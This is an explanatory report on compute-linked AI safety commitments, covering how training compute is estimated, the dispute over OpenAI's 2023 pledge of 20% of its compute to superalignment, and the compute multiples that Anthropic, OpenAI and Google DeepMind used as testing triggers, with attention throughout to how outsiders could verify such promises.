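# Compute-linked safety commitments by frontier AI developers and how they can be independently verified

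## What compute-linked commitments are and what checking one involves

A compute-linked safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer that ties a safety measure to computing power, or compute. A developer might promise to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities whenever a new model takes four times as much compute to train as the last model it tested. Or it might promise a fraction of its compute to safety research, as OpenAI did in 2023 with a pledge of 20%. The companies that make these promises train the most capable general-purpose models, and outsiders see little of the compute the promises refer to.

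Developers usually make promises about testing in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for and limit severe risks from their models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Nine also state when or how often the developer will test. Developers can use compute here to measure whether a model has grown enough to need testing again.

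### Units and a worked estimate

Compute is the computing work or capacity used to train, study and run AI models. The compute used in a single training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

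The GPU-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour, is the more natural unit for a company's whole compute budget. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common standard, most often Nvidia's H100. The research group Epoch AI does this in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving their models.

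The standard rule for estimating a training run is

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, explains where the 6 comes from. Running the model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to correct the parameters takes about four more.

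Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Converting this to GPU-hours requires a chip speed and a utilisation rate, which is the fraction of its top speed that the chip achieves in practice. An H100 can perform close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. At 40%, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the run takes 1.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. That is about 42 million GPU-hours, or 87 days on 20,000 chips. The same run would take 28 million GPU-hours at 60% utilisation and 83 million at 20%. An outsider can therefore convert between FLOP and GPU-hours only roughly unless the developer also gives its utilisation.

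The rule gives close estimates. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that it gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP from a detailed calculation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the utilisation. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on its AI law, applies it to a small language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. At 50% utilisation, the result is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

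The Commission accepts either method so long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A trigger based on growth compares two such estimates. If their errors ran in opposite directions, a reported fourfold increase could be a true increase of anywhere from 2.2 to 7.4 times. Using the same method for both models would cancel much of the error, which is a good reason to specify the method in the commitment.

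### Why compute became the yardstick

Compute is one of the few things a developer knows about a model before training it, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires a trained model. A large training run ties up tens of thousands of chips for months, so the developer has to plan it closely. Heim and Koessler point out that the developer can therefore put precautions such as stronger security in place before training starts.

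Capability has also generally risen with compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better have tended to perform better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily game the measure, because using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model. A cloud company can also measure how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data.

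Compute does not measure danger directly. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is loose. They conclude that a compute threshold should decide which models get a closer look, and that tests of those models should then decide which safeguards they need. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, takes much the same view in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, treating compute as a stand-in until direct measures of capability mature.

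Compute has become a worse proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so some commitments use effective compute, which multiplies raw compute by the gain from better algorithms. Training that teaches a model to reason at length is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart that had extra reasoning training and more time to think. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77% with a small amount of additional compute, too little to reach a trigger set at a large multiple of training compute.

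This objection applies to promises that use compute to estimate how capable a model is. It is much weaker against a promise to spend a share of compute on safety research, because there compute measures effort, much as money would.

### Triggers, shares and limits

Compute can enter a promise in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

A trigger commitment requires a developer to do something, usually run a round of tests, once a model's training compute passes a set level or a set multiple of an earlier model's. Laws also use triggers, with fixed levels such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union. To check whether a model has passed the trigger, an outsider needs its training compute, and also the earlier model's if the commitment uses a multiple. Compute figures cannot show whether the developer then did the tests properly.

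A share commitment reserves a fraction of the company's compute for safety work. Checking it means sorting everything the company runs into safety and other work, which is a far larger job than measuring one training run. The same 20% share could slow capability development at one company and not at another, depending on where the extra safety compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before if the extra safety compute comes out of what customers would have used, but if it comes out of capability research, they arrive later and safety researchers have more time before each one.

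A limit caps scale or pace, typically until some condition is met. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the example of a pause on all training runs above a certain size until the developer has put the required safeguards in place. It also describes unconditional limits, such as a standing cap of 10% on the share of compute that goes to AI research and development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a similar cap of 15% on capabilities R&D, the research and training that makes models more capable. To check a limit, an outsider has to establish that the company did not use any of its chips to exceed it, which is harder than confirming a run the company has declared.

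### What a checkable promise has to fix

Experts disagree about which compute to count, even for a single training run. If a developer has one model write practice material for another, generating 100 samples and keeping the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, unless the material is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would count none of that compute, because the material does not itself change the new model's parameters and the developer could reuse it elsewhere. They acknowledge, however, that the EU law lists such data among the things to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and leave out all later refinement. They reasoned in 2024 that refinement usually added around 1% and at most about 14%. Leaving it out had begun to matter by the following year, when Erben and colleagues cited an estimate of roughly 20%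 of the compute budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The word "operation" also needs a definition. Some measuring tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one floating-point operation (FLOP), according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, while chip makers' speed figures usually count them as two.

Checking a commitment to devote a share of compute to safety requires deciding which work counts as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the full version of the proposal above, classifies any compute that makes models more able as capabilities compute, even if the same work also makes them safer. A company that counted such mixed projects as safety work would report a larger safety share for the same research.

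A developer's safety share depends on what counts as safety work and what total it is divided by. Dean and Larsen describe an invented company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities R&D, 4% on other R&D and 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse, with most of the rest going to customers. The company could honestly report a safety share of 4% if it counts only the other R&D, 8% if it adds the classifiers, or about 6% if it divides the other R&D by R&D compute alone. The total also depends on whose chips are counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of the compute they use.

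The total also changes over time, so a promise has to specify a date or period. A company with 100,000 chips that reserves a tenth of them sets aside 10,000. If it later has 400,000 chips and the reserve has not grown, the share has fallen to 2.5%, and whether the company has broken its promise depends on which total it meant. If a promise to spend a certain amount over several years has no milestones, outsiders can't test it until the end. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks.

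When a compute threshold triggers a duty, the developer can use measured compute if the duty is to test before release, but must rely on a forecast if the duty falls due before training. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer commits its chips and fixes its training set-up between a few days and two weeks before the main run, and that the final compute count is available only when training ends, typically two to six months after it began.

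Checking a commitment also requires someone to measure the compute used. The developer has the fullest records, but a cloud company that rents out the chips has its own billing data, and a government may receive some figures in advance. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a developer could share before a training run, including the expected FLOP, the start and end dates, and the size and location of the computing cluster. These figures are related, so a false one would tend to conflict with the others.

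Finally, METR's comparison lists nine elements that safety frameworks have in common, and a penalty for breaching a commitment is not among them. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, so a checker must know which version was in force at the time. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish compute figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial disclosures.

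### Reports, audits and proofs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study of possible agreements between states, defines verifiability as the extent to which each party can determine whether the others are complying. The same definition applies to commitments a company makes to the public. How confidently the public can judge the company's compliance depends on where the evidence comes from.

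The weakest evidence is the company's own report. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute and a plan to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, an attempt to measure training runs independently, notes that the legal thresholds in Europe and California also depend entirely on developers' own reports.

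An outsider can still test a report for consistency. Suppose the developer of the invented model above declared 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, but also 120 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. Those figures would imply a utilisation of 14%, which is below the normal range. Either something went badly wrong with the run or the model received more training than the developer declared. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both kinds of estimate. They also acknowledge that all the numbers come from the developer, so a dishonest developer could make them agree. Even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a moderately false figure could pass the check.

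In an audit, an independent party examines the underlying records, such as job logs, code and cloud bills. Lifland divides this into two checks: whether the compute the auditor can see was used as the company claims, and whether the auditor can see all of the company's compute. Without the second check, an auditor could certify an account that is accurate but covers only half the company's chips.

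A technical proof would use evidence from the hardware, or from a mathematical check on the training records, that holds even if the developer is trying to cheat. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) observes that compute suits this better than most aspects of AI work, because it is a physical quantity and only a few companies have large amounts of it. The tools are at an early stage. The experiment in *FLOP Around and Find Out* ran on a machine with two older Nvidia chips, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s.

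Proofs based on measurements of chip activity suit some commitments better than others. The measurements can show how many operations a cluster performed, which is most of what a verifier needs to tell whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold that triggers a commitment. They do not show what the operations were for. A thousand GPU-hours can look the same in these measurements whether they went to safety research or a better coding model, so checking a pledge to spend a share of compute on safety will probably still require a person who can read the code and ask the researchers what they were doing.

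## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and made the best-known promise to spend a share of compute on safety. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. People who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%, while OpenAI maintained that it was keeping its promise, and the pledge's wording is compatible with both claims.

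### What OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it on large amounts of compute to work on aligning more capable systems.

In an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike gave three reasons why this would take so much compute. If AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, more compute makes the judgements better. A method that automatically explains a model's internal workings could be run across the whole of the largest model. Once an automated researcher existed, OpenAI would want to run it as much as it could.

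The 20% applied to a fixed amount of compute. Leike told Wiblin that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time and everything it had ordered, so compute ordered later fell outside the promise. Much of the coverage left out this detail. The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the team in a newsletter as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Even Wiblin, introducing the interview, referred to over 20% of the company's computational resources.

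One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. In a July 2023 podcast interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike first said the compute was for "this effort", then said it was for the broader effort of aligning superintelligence. He told Wiblin more explicitly that OpenAI had allocated the compute to the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team better at large-scale work might then use most of the compute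 on it.

### What Fortune reported

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. A few days later, Fortune published an investigation by Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

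OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and these sources said the team's budget was far below the promised level. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

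One source in the same article said that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. The 1% and 2% figures are part of a possible schedule, not estimates of what the team received.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances against the company. They also had reason to stay silent, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised it, though Altman, its chief executive, said it had never taken any back. Leike supported the central complaint under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder.

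The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Internal politics may explain part of the shortage if the five are right, but a shortage from the first months would suggest that OpenAI never set the compute aside.

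### One team, one problem or all safety work

In a US Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge. They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research if not.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years. He added that the commitment had always been to safety work across the company, not to a single team. Altman made the same point on X, in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing that OpenAI had committed at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company". In his passage on compute, Kwon did not say how much OpenAI had used so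 far.

OpenAI was right that the pledge was never for one team alone. It said in the announcement that it expected contributions from many teams, and Leike said the same publicly within weeks, long before the dispute. So Kahn's reporting on the team's budget cannot show how much compute OpenAI spent on the problem in total.

However, the 2024 replies also broadened the purpose of the compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised it for aligning superintelligence, and said the new team's work would add to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would naturally include those existing efforts. It could even include routine monitoring of AI systems, which can take a lot of compute. In August 2026 OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026,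 *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A company could meet the broad version of the promise largely with work it would have done anyway.

The most natural reading of the 2023 text is that the pledge covers any OpenAI team's research on aligning superintelligence, but not ordinary safety work on current products. This reading lies between the other two, and neither side has published a compute figure for it.

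### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

The dispute over whether OpenAI pledged 20% or 5% a year arises because the pledge's wording is ambiguous. Compute that a company has "secured" is a stock of chips, which keep working for years. OpenAI could have meant using a fifth of those chips for alignment throughout the four years, which is 20% a year, or using a fifth of one year's output from the chips, spread over four years, which is 5% a year.

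This example uses invented numbers to show how much the compute for alignment depends on how the pledge is read. It assumes that the chips OpenAI had secured in July 2023 supply 100 units of compute in the first year, and that the company's total then triples every year. The table gives the compute for alignment under four readings, with its share of the company's total in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
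|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |
| Fixed 20 units a year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| Fixed 5 units a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |

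Many people took the pledge to mean 20% of all OpenAI's compute, which would come to 800 units over four years. The least demanding readings come to 20 units. The words "secured to date" rule out the 800-unit reading, but the announcement is too vague to tell whether OpenAI pledged 80 units or 20.

The baseline also depends on chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it had already ordered enough to bring its total to 300 units in the second year, then by Leike's definition a fifth of the secured compute would be 60 units a year once those chips arrived. The share would stay at 20% for two years before falling to 6.7% and then 2.2%. An outsider who knew only how many chips OpenAI was running in July 2023 would get the wrong baseline.

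Because these shares fall over time, a later percentage is evidence of a breach only if it comes with a date and the company's total compute at that date. Suppose a reporter learned that alignment research was getting 1% of OpenAI's compute. In the first year of the example, that would be 1 unit, well short of even the 5-unit reading. In the fourth year, it would be 27 units, more than the 20-unit reading requires.

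Whether Kahn's findings show a breach depends on how the pledge is read. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its July 2023 compute every year, with most of it going to the Superalignment team, it had broken the promise by May 2024. If it promised 5% a year, the findings are less conclusive, because a budget far below 20% can still reach 5%. If OpenAI could leave most of the spending to the last year, nobody can establish a breach before July 2027.

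The last reading, that OpenAI planned to spend most of the compute late, fits the wording of the pledge but is hard to reconcile with the company's conduct. OpenAI would have had good reason to tell the researchers about such a plan, because they needed to plan their experiments around it, but by Kahn's account nobody told them. OpenAI also disbanded the team, which it had called its main research bet, before most of the compute would have been due.

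### The case for flexibility

There are good reasons not to spend a fifth of a company's compute on a new research programme from the first day. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing alignment methods was ready to run at scale. He told Filan that the team would spend roughly two years on research problems, and that most of the work after that would be engineering. The team would have needed a modest amount of compute at first and much more later, so a flat 20% might have left chips idle or encouraged large experiments of little value. Wiblin noted that the team might have had an extremely large amount of compute per person.

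A company should also be able to move compute to a better method if early experiments show that the first one fails, and OpenAI's 2023 announcement said that it expected its priorities to "evolve substantially". After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a different but defensible approach to safety, with much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI had also moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm, a change that Holmes discussed in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Working alongside the people building new models may help researchers get their methods used, although Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would prioritize safety enough.

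These arguments justify changing which safety projects get the compute and when, but not reducing the total. In the example above, OpenAI could move all 20 units from one alignment method to another and still keep its promise. If it used 15 of them to train a new product, it would have to give safety work another 15 units later.

The risk of idle chips also doesn't explain the refusals that Kahn reported. The team was asking for more compute while its budget was far below the promised level, so it evidently had experiments it wanted to run. OpenAI's leaders may have judged those experiments weak, or may have needed the chips for something urgent. But if the company had set the compute aside, the team should not have had to compete for spare capacity.

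### What would have settled the dispute

OpenAI did not publish the information an outsider would have needed to decide whether it kept its promise: how many chips of each type it held and had on order on 5 July 2023, how much compute alignment was due to receive each year, which teams and projects counted toward the pledge, and how many GPU-hours each of them used. It also did not publish which requests its leaders refused and why, which would have helped to distinguish a sensible change of plan from a broken promise.

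Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its four-year research goal. In its announcement, OpenAI did not make a similar promise about the compute or set a date before 2027 for reporting how much it had used.

OpenAI must have had some of the missing information. It could not have set quarterly budgets or ruled on requests for extra chips without some record of how compute was allocated, and an independent auditor could have compared those records with the pledge. The schedule and the list of qualifying work, however, may never have existed. If Kahn's source is right that OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20%, even an auditor with full access to its records would have had to ask the company what it had promised.

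## Compute increases as triggers for safety testing

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework that called for retesting a model after its effective compute increased by a set multiple. This looks easier to check than OpenAI's 20% pledge because it specifies a number and an event, but each company has to estimate effective compute for itself. OpenAI dropped its multiple in 2025, and Anthropic did the same in 2026.

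### Effective compute

Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms since a fixed starting point. If a developer uses three times as many operations as it did for its last model, and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, effective compute has grown ninefold.

A developer can count the operations used in training, but it has to infer the gain from better methods. Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques, and proposed to estimate it from how capabilities scale. A developer can plot how well models trained with its old methods predict text at different amounts of compute, then find the point on that curve that matches the new model. Suppose the new model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the old methods would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to predict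 text equally well. The new model's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gain from better methods is threefold.

Whether a model reaches an effective compute trigger depends on what the developer measures. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas relevant to its safety thresholds, such as coding and science. A model that had improved fivefold on coding and threefold on science could fall on either side of a 4x trigger, depending on the weights. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Google DeepMind's definition of effective compute uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. OpenAI used the term without defining it.

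### The 2x, 4x and 6x intervals

Under its first policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better tools.

In its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

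Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, was more tentative, saying the company was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company estimated that a sixfold increase would mean a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. This fits the rule that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If a developer increases both equally, each grows by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

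A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind both planned a safety buffer. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that level is 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. That is still a third below the dangerous level, which would let Anthropic keep training while the tests ran. Google DeepMind chose 6x for both the buffer and the interval, so the same model's next test would come at 594 units, only 6 units below the dangerous level.

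OpenAI removed the 2x rule in April 2025. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests new and updated systems that could plausibly cross a capability threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. These include every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a use of the framework that August. After testing a forthcoming model, Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

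Google DeepMind (2025) kept its early-warning tests at the core of version 3 of its framework and described a fuller assessment around them, which includes explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, another set of thresholds based on what a model can do.

As of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no compute multiple that triggers testing. The company instead publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers and its safeguards, every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it does so within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

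### How often the tests would fall due

The number of tests that a multiple sets off in a year is

tests per year = log(growth in effective compute) ÷ log(multiple)

If raw compute triples and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 9x, which is more than one fourfold increase but less than two (16x). The formula gives 1.6 tests with a 4x trigger, 3.2 with a 2x trigger and 1.2 with a 6x trigger. The table also shows the result for raw compute alone and for two growth rates taken from Anthropic's 2025 policy.

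| Growth in one year | Tests at 2x | Tests at 4x | Tests at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (raw compute only) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 9x (with better algorithms) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 11.8x (Anthropic's estimate, without post-training) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 35x (Anthropic's estimate, with post-training) | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Anthropic estimated that from about 2018 to 2024, raw compute for leading models grew 4.2x a year and better algorithms contributed another 2.8x a year, for a combined 11.8x. It multiplied this by an informal estimate of 3x for post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run, to get 35x. Anthropic used the 35x rate to define one of its capability thresholds, but its test trigger compared models before post-training. The same document therefore used "effective compute" in two senses, and an outsider who applied the 35x rate to the test trigger would expect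 2.6 tests a year instead of 1.8.

The time limit would usually have triggered testing before the increase in compute did. If effective compute grows 9x a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, by which time Anthropic's original three-month limit would have passed twice. Effective compute would have to grow more than 256x a year to reach the 4x trigger within three months, and about 1,300x a year to reach Google DeepMind's 6x trigger in that time.

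These figures assume smooth growth, but developers train models in discrete sizes. If a company trains a model with the same methods as its last one and ten times the compute, it reaches the 4x trigger about 40% of the way through the run. The compute trigger mattered mainly because it required a test at that point, before the model was finished and perhaps before the next scheduled test.

### Why compute lost ground

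An outsider cannot check the algorithmic part of effective compute. If a company doubles its raw compute and estimates a 1.9x gain from better algorithms, its effective compute has grown 3.8x and no test is due under a 4x rule. If it estimates a 2.1x gain, the total is 4.2x and a test is due. Both estimates could be honest, but a company in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the lower one. Even perfect records of the company's chips would show an outsider only that raw compute had doubled.

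Developers have also found more ways to improve a model without a much larger training run. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm" and that it was releasing models more often as a result. Better prompts and software that lets a model use tools can also add capabilities after training. Anthropic had no metric for such gains, so it tested for them at regular time intervals. Even in 2023, its compute trigger covered only some of the ways a model could improve.

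Frequent testing also proved hard to do well. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published the results on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one risk area the tests were not designed to establish the 6x buffer because Anthropic's methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It also replaced the 6x buffer with informal forecasts.

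The three-day delay was trivial, and allowing six months may well produce better tests. But Anthropic could report the delay precisely only because the rule contained a deadline. A looser promise to test when appropriate would have left no lapse to report. Even with the deadline, outsiders learned of the delay from Anthropic.

By 2026, interpreting test results had become a bigger problem than deciding when to test. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get more evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A compute trigger cannot resolve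 this uncertainty, even if the company measures compute accurately.

### Compute as an early, cheap signal

Compute is easier to defend as a first screen, which is how Anthropic used it in versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, a model needed no further testing if its effective compute was less than 4x that of the last fully tested model and less than six months of other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment. A model that reached either limit had to go through one, ideally within about a month. For the assessment, Anthropic had to work out how attackers might use the model, design tests for those uses, and try to draw out dangerous abilities from a version without safety training. Measuring compute takes far less work, and the developer already has most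 of the information.

A fixed multiple also leaves the company less discretion, because it requires a test even if nobody there suspects that the model might be dangerous. OpenAI can now apply its framework to a model still in development, but only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models in use, and include an internal model only if the company has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks. Both rules depend on someone in the company already suspecting a danger.

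For an outside checker, raw compute would be a better basis for this screen than effective compute. In the worked example, a trigger at every doubling of raw compute leads to 1.6 tests a year, the same number as Anthropic's 4x trigger on effective compute, without requiring anyone to estimate the algorithmic gain. The raw trigger would miss a year in which a company made great progress with no extra chips, so it would still need a calendar limit and capability tests alongside it. This limitation is a reason to combine compute with other triggers rather than remove it, particularly for models still in training.

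### Anthropic's policy from version 1.0 to 3.4

In the first version, the test intervals supported Anthropic's promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Its models were then at level 2, and level 3 required stronger security and protection against misuse. If a test gave a warning before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume once the security was in place, or once it had shown that the test was too cautious and replaced it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

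Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, shifted its focus to capability thresholds. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. In May 2025 the company activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time.

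Version 2.2 still used compute to limit training. If a model needed level 3 security that Anthropic had not yet put in place, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit the next increase to less than 4x.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its level 3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even leading states could not steal or misuse the models. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, but it has set security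 research goals and made some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The four revisions since then have been smaller. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development even when the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 required the complete Risk Report to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

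Compute is still part of the threshold for automated AI research and development. In 2025 Anthropic set the upper version of this threshold at two years of average progress in one year. At 35x a year, that meant 35², which it rounded to about 1,000x. Version 3.4 uses smaller numbers in its example. If normal progress is 3x from compute and 3x from algorithms, or 9x a year, then doubling the rate gives about 81x a year, because the second year's 9x multiplies the first year's.

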